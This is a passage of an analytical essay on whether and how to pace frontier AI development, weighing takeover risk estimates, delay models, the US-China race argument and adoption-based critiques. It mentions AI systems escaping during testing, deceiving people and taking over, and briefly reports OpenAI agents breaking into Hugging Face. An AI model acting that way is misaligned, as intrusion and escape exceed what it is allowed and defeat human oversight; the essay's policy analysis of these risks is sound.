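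Christiano argues that if an AI company noticed during an intelligence explosion that its models were becoming dangerous, it would want to stop. But it would fear that stopping would only let somebody else continue, because its security is too weak to keep a determined government from stealing the models or the methods behind them. He wants companies to fix their security before then. He also doubts that their risk assessment and governance are good enough for them to notice the danger in time.

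Paul Christiano puts the risk of AI takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers go at full speed. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. If that figure applies whenever superintelligence arrives, a one-in-three chance of arrival within the year gives a 17% risk of disaster, which fits his other statements.

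OpenAI's position is closer to Amodei's than to Christiano's. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the employees' letter, which has 1,224 signatures, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories request only the ability to slow development, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they do not request a stop or a pause. Someone can therefore sign the letter without believing that development should slow yet.

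*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk also responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and observes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on the pace of development can protect whichever company is ahead when it begins. This is a good reason for governments to set and enforce the limit, as Amodei proposes in his second essay, but it doesn't show that the limit is unnecessary.

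### What Anthropic did

Anthropic delayed the first and largest stage of training its next model, called pre-training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company moved staff to security and monitoring during the delay and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that no safety incident prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if its security was still unsatisfactory in January.

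Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. He said even a short wait stops a new model from immediately working on its successor, and that Anthropic might lengthen the wait.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate the start of recursive self-improvement from extremely dangerous AI. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

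The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. If a new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *w* days costs

*w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days of progress.

If each new model doubles the speed of development, each wait delays progress by half its length. Anthropic's six waits would then delay the dangerous model by 6 weeks, and the recommended waits would delay it by 6 to 9 months. If each model brings a smaller gain, the delays are shorter. The rule therefore slows development most when self-improvement is fastest, which is useful, but a company would need much longer waits to get the time Amodei wanted.

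### The AI Futures Project's plans

A week after the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four ways the US government could enforce pacing.

| Option | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | A stopgap, since companies cannot resume training under it |
| Limits on computing power | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Slows development most at low levels of capability, when time is worth less |
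| Older models for AI research | Companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors have to decide which uses count as AI research |
| Maximum risk | Each company keeps its risk of causing an existential catastrophe below 1% a month | Assessors have to estimate a risk that nobody can observe directly |

The project would start with the simplest option, then adopt either the second or the third as it worked towards the last. The second option leaves 5% of computing power for improving models. With a few exceptions, companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, because a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research. A company that secretly used its safety allocation to improve its models would then have to share the improvement with its competitors.

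For the fourth option, the project gives an example in which AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating programming to dominating the best human experts. Full speed carries a 75% chance of takeover, and careful regulation could lower it to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. If three companies share the 40% equally over 18 months, each may run a risk *r* a month, where

(1 − *r*)^(3 × 18) = 0.60, so *r* ≈ 0.9%.

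However, pacing is meant to lengthen this period. If it lasted 30 months, the limit would have to be about 0.6% to keep the total at 40%. Even that would be very high by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules, which the project cites, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

The project estimates that China is 4 to 8 months behind, but would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and algorithms. Slowing development in the US alone can therefore gain at most about a year. An international agreement could gain years or even decades. The project's *AI 2040: Plan A* describes one in which countries make all their AI research public and modify data centres so they can run existing models but not train new ones.

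Chips would accumulate during a long agreement, and if it collapsed, developers could use them all at once for a very fast takeoff. A short domestic pause mostly avoids this danger. To address it, *Plan A* includes a deterrent called "mutually assured compute destruction". Inspectors would also need devices that governments could not tamper with, and engineers have yet to develop some of them.

The forecast matters most to the project's members in deciding when to begin pacing. All of them want aggressive pacing once AI can automate programming, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Some think starting it immediately would be clearly good and others think it would be neutral or only slightly good, partly because their forecasts differ. All want to try a moderate version now, since officials and auditors will need the practice whichever forecast is right.

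### How long humanity should wait

The case for slowing development leaves open how long a slowdown should last. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* treats superintelligence as a "step risk", a single dangerous event, and nuclear war and asteroids as "state risks", which accumulate for as long as humanity is exposed to them. A superintelligence that shared human goals could remove the state risks, so waiting for a safer one prolongs people's exposure to them.

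Suppose a superintelligence launched now would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) with probability *A*, and another year of research would lower that probability by *a*. The chance that something else causes such a catastrophe during the year is *h*. Humanity comes through safely with probability

launch now: 1 − *A*

launch in a year: (1 − *h*)(1 − *A* + *a*).

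When *a* and *h* are small, waiting is better if

*a* > *h*(1 − *A*).

The factor 1 − *A* appears because a nuclear war deprives humanity of a good future only if AI would not have destroyed it anyway. Binder derived a rule of this form in 2021. The 2022 paper uses the simpler test *a* > *h*, which is slightly less favourable to waiting.

It puts the risk from a superintelligence launched in 2022 at 50%, and assumes that research lowers this by one percentage point a year. Natural disasters such as asteroids add only 0.0001% a year. Nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics bring the total to a few thousandths of 1%. If these were the only other dangers, humanity should wait fifty years, until the risk from AI had fallen to zero.

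The strongest reason to hurry, according to the paper, is that new technologies such as engineered viruses could be far more dangerous. The table shows how long humanity should wait under the fuller rule if the risk again starts at 50% and falls by one percentage point a year.

| Chance of another existential catastrophe each year | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 0.003% | 50 years |
| 1% | 50 years |
| 1.25% | 30 years |
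| 1.5% | 17 years |
| 2% or more | None |

At 1% a year, the chance that some other catastrophe would destroy humanity's future within a century is 63%, so few people would expect to be in the lower half of the table. Errors about other risks are therefore fairly unlikely to change the recommendation to wait, but errors about research are much more likely to change it, because the figure of one point a year is a guess. If extra time produced no useful research, or if idle chips and growing international tension made the eventual launch more dangerous, waiting would achieve nothing.

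### When delay costs people their lives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a very different answer by counting only the interests of people now alive, though he says the interests of future generations deserve a separate analysis. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure ageing and disease.

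He first considers a choice between launching now and never launching. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly chance of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400 more years. With a probability *x* that the launch kills everybody, launching gives people longer lives on average if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 97%.

This threshold applies only if the alternative is to give up superintelligence for ever. Even if a patient should accept an operation with a 90% risk when no other will ever be available, they should wait a month if waiting lowers the risk to 50%. The threshold would also be lower, at 33%, if superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years.

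Bostrom therefore also models a choice of date. The rule has almost the same form as the one for humanity, but *h* becomes the chance *m* that an individual dies during the year. An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a constant *m* of 2.5%, hundreds of times the 0.003% used above. If research lowers the AI risk by a constant proportion *k* each year, people should wait until that risk has fallen to about

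*m* / (*m* + *k*).

These are the best delays with his figures for lifespans (*k* is calculated continuously):

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The falls are relative, so a 10% fall takes a 50% risk to 45%. Delays are longest at intermediate rates of progress, because people have little reason to wait when progress is very slow and don't have to wait long when it is very fast.

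If the existential risk from AGI is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, a delay of about nine years would be best for people now alive. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival, and put other existential risks at 0.003% a year, should wait about 71 years. Both calculations use the same forecasts of AI and the same estimates of safety progress, but the first treats each death during the delay as a large loss, while the second includes only events that end humanity's future.

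People now alive would also disagree about how long to wait. Under the same assumptions about risk and progress, someone with 60 years left to live should want to wait almost 13 years, while someone with 10 years left should want to wait only about four months. Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to the worst-off makes an early launch even more attractive.

The model's constant death rate of 2.5% a year exaggerates the harm of a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population. The rate among people now alive will rise as they get older, so 2.5% is too high at first and too low later. Using 0.8% throughout would lengthen the nine-year delay to about 19 years, and the right answer for people who age normally is somewhere in between.

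The nine-year delay would also grow to about 20 years if a successful launch gave people only 20 extra years of life. Caring less about the distant future generally favours waiting, because the centuries of extra life then count for less. But if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, the same preference can favour launching earlier.

Under many assumptions, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the table, waiting to build the system is not worthwhile at a risk of 50% if researchers can lower that risk by only 1% a year beforehand. If they can lower it by 90% a year once they have the system, they should pause for 1.7 years before deploying it. The plan works only if the finished system is safe to keep and study. Christiano doubts this because he expects someone to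 steal it. The plan would also fail if the system could escape during testing.

Neither rule includes the expected arrival date, but the date matters indirectly because an earlier arrival leaves less time for safety research. In the 2022 model, moving AGI from 2037 to 2027 raises the risk at arrival by ten percentage points. That higher risk makes a given delay easier to justify under the fuller rule, but it doesn't show how fast the risk would fall during the delay. A shorter forecast therefore supports a slowdown much more strongly when there is also evidence that safety research is working.

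### Rivals who keep going

One objection to a slowdown is that it could fail because other companies or countries carry on. The concern that China would carry on is also a leading argument for faster development. Campaigners for a slowdown have responded to the objection mainly by changing what they ask a single company to do.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause that ends if nobody follows. One leading company would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments, and move the staff to alignment and products. It could define the pause to suit its own teams and work with others on stricter terms later. Irving was replying to Scott Alexander, who had argued against unilateral pauses. He thinks Alexander's arguments fail against this kind because the company can resume training if no others pause.

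An alternative is for each company to promise to pause if the others do. Irving doubts that this would be easier. The companies would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether their rivals would really stop, and companies rarely act on such evidence. A company that stops without waiting for the others gives them something definite to respond to.

Irving's proposal limits the damage from failure but also the potential gain. A company three months ahead of its American competitors can lose about three months before it falls behind. *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten account of an earlier debate about pausing, describes the same idea, in which a leading company uses up its lead on safety when the time is right, and says that some companies had promised to do this, with varying credibility. Gaining the year or two that Amodei wants would require other companies, and eventually China,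 to join.

There has been some movement in that direction. Amodei writes that a White House accord on superintelligence has advocated embedded evaluators across the industry, and that the US has agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Neither measure limits the speed of development, but a government would struggle to verify such a limit without inspectors, or to respond to an accident abroad without being told about it.

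Enforcement could have drawbacks of its own. At a conference in November, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause in frontier training. The entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). This seems exaggerated for a short pause, since only a few companies train frontier models and auditors could watch their data centres. The problem is more serious for a ban lasting decades. At the threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that CFG cites, after five years a developer would need only about 1/240 of the computing power to train an equally capable model, so governments would have to watch many more people.

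### What the time is for

Joshua Achiam, a longtime OpenAI researcher, objects that nobody has said what the extra time is for. This objection applies to the fourth premise, and the answers given in the autumn varied in quality.

Amodei accepts that the objection was right in 2023, when campaigners first asked for a six-month pause. Models then could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks well enough for researchers to learn much about those dangers. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he thinks one or two years of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

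Christiano gives the most specific answer, because his pause ends when companies can protect their models and secrets, which an outside expert could test. Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that a company can use time this way, although the count of 18,000 fixed issues is hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious or how many remain.

Alignment has no comparable endpoint. Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and hopes that AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. A pause that ended before those systems existed would give people time to improve security and methods for supervising them, but might not produce a solution. The AI Futures Project's plan would reserve a quarter of computing power for safety research, but that research might not make progress. Anyone who proposes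 a one-year pause should therefore name the experiments or security measures it would allow, and the result that would justify resuming development.

### Pausing too early

In his November discussion with Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil thought it was too early to pause AI development. Patel opens his account of the discussion with the remark that if development stopped now, people still wouldn't understand what was at stake. Stronger models might make the danger clearer, and would also be better at helping with safety research. If nothing dramatic happens during a pause, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to accept another when it would do more good.

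Others reply that a first pause could make a second one easier. The AI Futures Project expects early pacing to set a precedent and teach officials how to do it. It also warns that people who plan to wait may miss their chance, since the government could change its mind or experts could take too long to agree that AI had reached the critical level.

Suppose a pause now would reduce the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, and a later pause would reduce it by ten. Pausing now is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the later pause by less than ten percentage points, since a ten-point drop would cancel the gain, and clearly worthwhile if it raises that chance. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a pause now would make a later one more or less likely, and by how much. Past emergencies don't settle the question. After covid, governments had more experience of lockdowns, but many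 voters were less willing to accept them.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks people worry far too much about stopping AI for too long. She argues that overregulation would do very little harm compared with failing to stop dangerous AI, and that a society that paused would be unlikely to forget such a valuable technology forever. Bostrom would consider the delay more harmful, because people die while they wait.

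The forecast affects this dispute. For someone who expects AI to take over AI research in 2027, a pause early that year would come just before the critical period, and there might be no later opportunity to save political support for. Someone who shares Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation has more reason to fear that a pause now would end, and be widely seen as a mistake, years before one was needed. That person could still support Christiano's conditions on security and the AI Futures Project's trials, because both would make a later pause easier to carry out.

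## How advocates of faster development use forecasts

Advocates of faster development use both early and late forecasts of AGI to support their case. Some expect AGI soon and conclude that their country has to reach it before a rival does, or that delay would withhold large benefits. Others expect it late, or dismiss the forecasts, and conclude that strict rules would address a danger that doesn't exist. Both groups want fewer restrictions, but evidence that supports one argument usually weakens the other.

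### The race argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher, gave the race argument its best-known form in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. His forecast rests on a method that Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, describes as "counting OOMs". An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a tenfold increase in the effective computing power behind a model. More computing power and better algorithms multiply each other, and Aschenbrenner expected each to add about half an order of magnitude a year. Over four years, that gives

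10^(4 × (0.5 + 0.5)) = 10,000 times as much effective computing power.

*Summary of Situational Awareness* describes Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast that AI would be able to do any remote job by about 2027. He expected it to then speed up AI research so much that vastly superhuman AI would arrive about a year later and give its owner a decisive military advantage. He thought China was still in contention, and that American AI companies protected their secrets so badly that China could steal them. He wanted the US to secure the companies, increase its electricity production by tens of percent and win the race. In the introduction to the series, he wrote that the US would be in an "all-out race" with the Chinese Communist Party if it was lucky, and in an all-out war if it was unlucky.

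The early date makes this argument urgent, but the decisive advantage comes from a fast takeoff. If capability doubles at a steady rate on some scale, the leader's advantage is

*leader's capability / rival's capability* = 2^(*lead* / *doubling time*).

A developer with a six-month lead is 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 therefore has much less reason to fear coming second by a few months if they expect a slow takeoff rather than a fast one.

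Aschenbrenner called controlling superhuman AI an unsolved but solvable problem, and warned that failure could easily be catastrophic. He also thought American safety work would achieve little if somebody else stole the models and ran them carelessly. Christiano shares that worry about theft, but wants AI companies to pause until they have fixed their security.

### From an essay to official policy

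In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. MeriTalk reported that this was the first of 32 recommendations, and that the commission wanted the Pentagon to give the project priority. The commission defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

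The recommendation set no date, although it makes sense only if AGI will arrive fairly soon. As Levin and Maas argued, a crash programme achieves little until researchers have solved the main theoretical problems. If AGI is thirty years away, Congress would do better to pay for basic research and train scientists.

Later US statements still described AI development as a race but did not repeat the forecast. In July 2025 the government published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". In January 2026 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, warned that America could lose its lead because of pessimism about AI, according to Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026). Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser who helped write the plan, announced his resignation in June. *White House AI Adviser Krishnan to Step Down*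 (2026) quotes him crediting President Trump with America's lead "in the AI race".

These statements make sense if the race is for customers, exports and military uses of ordinary AI, which a country can want to win no matter when AGI arrives. But commercial competition is a much weaker reason to accept a risk of catastrophe, because a country that loses market share can win it back. Aschenbrenner's argument justifies greater sacrifices only because he thinks the loser may never get another chance.

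### How much risk a lead is worth

Even someone who accepts that argument has to weigh the danger of losing against the danger of hurrying. Imagine a country with a 95% chance of staying ahead at full speed. Its own safe AGI has a value of 1, and a catastrophe has a value of 0. If a rival's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe, developing AGI carefully is better when

*chance of staying ahead with care* × (1 − *risk with care*) > 0.95 × (1 − *risk at full speed*).

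The table shows the minimum chance of staying ahead that makes care the better choice. In the last column, a safe victory by the rival is half as good as the country's own, and the rival runs the full-speed risk.

| Risk of catastrophe at full speed | Risk with care | Chance needed if rival's victory is worth nothing | Chance needed if it is worth half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 40% | 25% |
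| 50% | 25% | 63% | 48% |
| 10% | 5% | 90% | 86% |
| 2% | 1% | 94% | 93% |

The AI Futures Project used the figures in the top row for takeoff at full speed and under careful regulation. By those figures, a person who considers a Chinese victory as bad as extinction should still choose careful regulation if it leaves the US a 40% chance of staying ahead. Someone who puts the full-speed risk at 2% should give up almost none of the lead. Two people with the same forecast and the same fear of China can therefore disagree about racing because one thinks alignment is harder.

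### Whether China is racing, and why

The race argument also assumes that a rival is trying to build AGI first. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* notes that the commission's 2024 report described the US and China as "neck and neck" in critical and emerging technologies, with the lead varying by technology. That describes broad technological competition and is little evidence that China has a programme to build AGI.

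Chinese companies compete to build strong models, but by mid-2026 the Chinese government had not consolidated its AI projects, which *AI 2027* expected it to do in a serious race. In August 2025 the government set targets for how widely the economy should use AI by 2027 and 2030, which suggests that it cared a great deal about adoption. Chinese companies also let anyone download many of their best models. The government would have good reason to stop them if it expected the first superintelligence to settle the balance of power, although a country that is behind might publish models to win users and keep later ones secret.

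The original Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent. American leaders feared a German bomb, but Germany had abandoned its plans for an industrial-scale bomb programme in 1942, and the Allies learned this only late in the war. But China could start a race quickly if its leaders believed AGI was close, so its lack of a crash programme today is weaker evidence about 2028 than about the present.

American talk of a race could help to persuade them. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that his account makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. It draws on the work of Nathan Sears, who studied why governments failed to eliminate existential threats during the twentieth century. Sears argued that they failed because leaders who treated a threat as a matter of national defence prevailed over those who treated it as a danger to all humanity.

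A simple game shows how this could happen. Two countries each get 10 points if both are careful and 4 if both race. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. A country that trusts its rival has no wish to race. If it thinks the rival will race with probability *p*, however, care is better only when

10(1 − *p*) > 8(1 − *p*) + 4*p*, so *p* < 1/3.

An essay that raised American officials' estimate from 20% to 40% would therefore start a race that neither country wanted, because Chinese officials would see the American programme and raise their own estimate. This objection is weaker if China is already racing, because American silence would not change its plans. In either case, governments can lower *p* by letting inspectors in or by agreeing on limits that each can check.

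### The benefits of arriving sooner

Another argument for speed rests on AGI's benefits rather than on competition with a foreign rival. If AGI could soon cure diseases and make people much richer, people lose a lot with each year of delay. An early arrival date strengthens the argument as it applies to people now alive, because more of them would live to benefit. Bostrom's delay model is a careful version of this argument, although its results often favor waiting.

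Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* makes a more political case. The company argues that no single answer to what makes a good life is objectively right, so it wants to give everyone superintelligence and let them decide for themselves, rather than keep it under central control. This argument is more about who should have superintelligence than when they should get it, and it assumes that each person's superintelligence will reliably do what that person wants. If alignment fails, wide distribution creates many uncontrolled systems instead of one.

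How much people lose from a delay also depends on how quickly society can use new AI. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates three claims that people often accept together: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. Someone can accept the first two and doubt the third. If hospitals need ten years to adopt the models that already exist, patients may lose much less than a year of progress from a one-year pause in frontier development.

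In a statement that Willison (2026) quoted in September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need for defences against other AI. He says such models could secure infrastructure and protect people from rogue agents. But he also warns against using this as an excuse for recklessness, and says that racing at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes.

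Faster development helps defenders only if it increases their head start over attackers. If attackers copy each new model six months after its release, releasing a model three months earlier gives everyone the capability sooner but leaves defenders with the same six-month head start. Giving defenders private access before release would help them more. Faster development lengthens the head start over attackers who build their own models and cannot copy the leader's, so this argument also depends partly on who the rivals are.

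### GPT-5 and the case against special rules

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many users found it less impressive than expected. Two days later, Sacks wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported the post, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduced it in full.

Sacks said those narratives had predicted a rapid takeoff in which one model improved itself and left the rest behind. Instead, the leading models had similar benchmark scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were developing different strengths. He expected open models to offer 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. People also still had to set AI's goals, prompt it and check its work, so he considered predictions of mass job losses as overhyped as AGI. He thought the most likely dystopia was an alliance of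 corporate and state power that used AI for censorship, and that strong competition would make this harder.

Krishnan went further in a post that Mowshowitz (2025) quotes in *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*. He called the idea of imminent AGI harmful, a distraction and "effectively proven wrong".

Sacks's observations were good evidence that no company had begun a runaway takeoff by August 2025, but much weaker evidence about whether one would begin later. The forecasts he criticised expected takeoff to follow the automation of AI research, and companies can stay close in capability until then. Sacks acknowledged that the situation could change.

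GPT-5 did not break the existing trend either. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* pointed out that the model's score fitted the exponential growth in METR's time horizon. It also reported a METR finding that favoured the sceptics, that AI agents often wrote working code that developers could not use without further changes. Mowshowitz thought Krishnan's claim was reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year, but not for the longer periods that matter to policy.

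Mowshowitz also quotes Greenblatt, who thinks people should not change their plans very much if their median forecast moves from six years away to fifteen, but should if the chance of fully automating AI research within three years rises from 20% to 50%. By this standard, a disappointing launch matters if it greatly reduces the chance of an early arrival, and the launch of a single model that followed the trend could not reduce it that much.

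Even if AGI arrives late, AI may still need special rules, because a government may need years to prepare and some serious harms do not require AGI. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, although they could not replace skilled workers across the economy. A late forecast is a reason to reject rules meant only to control superintelligence, but it is a poor objection to requirements for security, testing and incident reports.

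### What Sacks and Krishnan said in 2026

AI progress in 2026 made it harder to claim that nobody need worry about AGI arriving early. At the start of the year, for example, Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. But by November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) thought that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. He based this largely on how quickly AI had improved at work with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

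Krishnan left the White House at the end of June, as Trump was considering government stakes in AI companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026). In his farewell post, he said he would work on some of the "large challenges facing America on AI". Also in June, the administration made Anthropic withdraw two models, even though it had earlier dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent.

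Sacks gave up his White House role in March and now chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (CBS News, 2026) quotes him as saying of the fears that spread in September, "I think this is becoming a panic". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the two companies called for pacing, he told them they were free to slow down, since they were the frontier. But he opposed exempting them from antitrust law, which he said would let them "form a cartel", and he opposed any approval process that would replace product liability.

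This position no longer depends on AGI arriving late. Someone could expect superintelligence next year and still think that market pressure and lawsuits will make companies careful. But liability works best for harms that a company can pay for. A company worth $1 trillion that risks causing $20 trillion of damage can lose only a twentieth of that amount, and nobody could sue after an AI takeover. Governments can also combine liability with rules specific to AI. The EU will apply strict product liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026, and it still has the AI Act.

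His advice on antitrust is easier for one company to follow than for several. Any company can pause on its own, as Irving proposes, but regulators may object when competitors agree to hold back a product. Government limits, as Amodei proposes, would not need an antitrust exemption.

### The same date with opposite conclusions

GPT-5 also led the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus to say that AGI was unlikely to arrive soon, but he drew a different lesson than Sacks did. He wrote in the New York Times that the world should rethink its approach to AI, including regulation, which he has long wanted to strengthen. Mowshowitz reports that Marcus expected AGI in 8 to 15 years and thought 2029 "awfully unlikely". The table lists him with three people already discussed.

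| | Favours speed | Favours caution |
|---|---|---|
| **Early date** | Aschenbrenner, 2024: AGI by about 2027, so the US must secure its AI companies and reach superintelligence before China | Christiano, November 2026: a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, so companies should pause |
| **Late date, or no early one** | Sacks, August 2025: rapid takeoff has not happened and AGI is overhyped, so vigorous competition should continue | Marcus, 2025: AGI in 8 to 15 years, but current AI is unreliable and regulation needs rethinking |

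Marcus's range of roughly 2033 to 2040 is late only compared with the others. Mowshowitz thinks a date that close would justify preparing for AGI at great cost.

Aschenbrenner and Christiano both expect a fast takeoff, so that forecast can't explain why Aschenbrenner favors hurrying and Christiano favors pausing. Aschenbrenner treats alignment as solvable during the race, while Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. Christiano would lose much of his reason to pause if he became confident that alignment would work, as Aschenbrenner would lose much of his reason to hurry if he came to believe that China would stop when the US did.

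The speed of takeoff matters more to Sacks. He expects competing companies to keep one another in check, which depends on none of them suddenly pulling far ahead. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) also gives reasons to doubt runaway self-improvement. Someone who agrees with them can expect human-level AI soon without accepting the race argument, because second place would still be a strong position.

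People also differ in how much weight they give to those alive today. This affects how long a delay they would accept, as it does in Bostrom's model. They would still differ on this even if they all agreed on the forecast, the difficulty of alignment and China's intentions.

### The 2026 campaign against AI safety groups

Accelerationists have also attacked the people who issue the warnings. Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in a series of posts that received 173 million views in just over two weeks. The backlash began almost immediately, with accounts on X calling safety advocates a "doomer cult", linking them to left-wing politics, and accusing them of running a paid campaign to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Around that time, Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX".

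Tyler Johnston, a critic of the AI industry, wrote the most detailed account of the campaign, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts, and identified dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including criticism of METR and the claim that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. All nine became much more common right after Coxon resigned.

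Johnston found that much of the activity came from accounts linked to the industry, its political groups and the White House. He named the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the advocacy groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. He also found prolific critics with no known industry ties, and some on the left who dismissed safety fears as industry hype.

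His evidence shows who repeated these arguments better than it shows that anyone coordinated them. Keyword searches for attacks will find accounts that make attacks, and a sudden increase after a post with 173 million views could come from many people reacting independently. Payment records or shared instructions would be stronger evidence of coordination. A comparable count of posts by safety groups and their supporters would show whether the pattern was unusual.

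Those accused reply that safety groups are the ones running a well-funded campaign, and that the companies calling for pacing would profit from rules that shut out competitors. Sacks also questioned whether METR was independent enough to evaluate Anthropic. Each complaint has some basis. Johnston himself acknowledges that many well-funded groups promote warnings about AI, and METR depends on Anthropic for access.

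Tracing funding can show readers which claims need outside checking, but it cannot show whether a forecast is right. Both sides have enough money to make the other look suspect. Sacks raised his doubts about METR in September, before it published its assessment of Anthropic. A critic who distrusts that assessment can now dispute specific claims, such as the estimate that progress had doubled.

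## The case against organising the debate around an arrival date

People who want to speed up AI development and those who want to slow it down often argue from an expected arrival date for AGI. Some critics think the date is the wrong place to start. They object that AI's effects depend on how quickly people adopt it, that forecasts serve the companies that make them, or that talk of future AGI distracts from the harm AI already does. These objections don't depend on one another.

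### Why adoption might matter more than the date

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the adoption argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that its largest economic and social effects will take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor.

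They divide the path from research to those effects into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products. People then learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster research may do little to speed up the last stage. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it have become obvious.

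In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) also warn against confusing access with use. Almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

For this reason they decline to write dated scenarios. When the *AI 2027* team asks them what 2027 will look like, they answer that it will look much like 2025. They found it strange that GPT-5's disappointing launch won them readers. They expect AI's effects to come slowly even if capabilities improve quickly, so in their view neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their argument.

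An invented example shows where this works. Suppose that each effect below follows AGI after the delay shown:

| Effect | Delay after AGI | If AGI arrives in 2028 | If AGI arrives in 2038 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use it for cyberattacks | Under a year | 2028 | 2038 |
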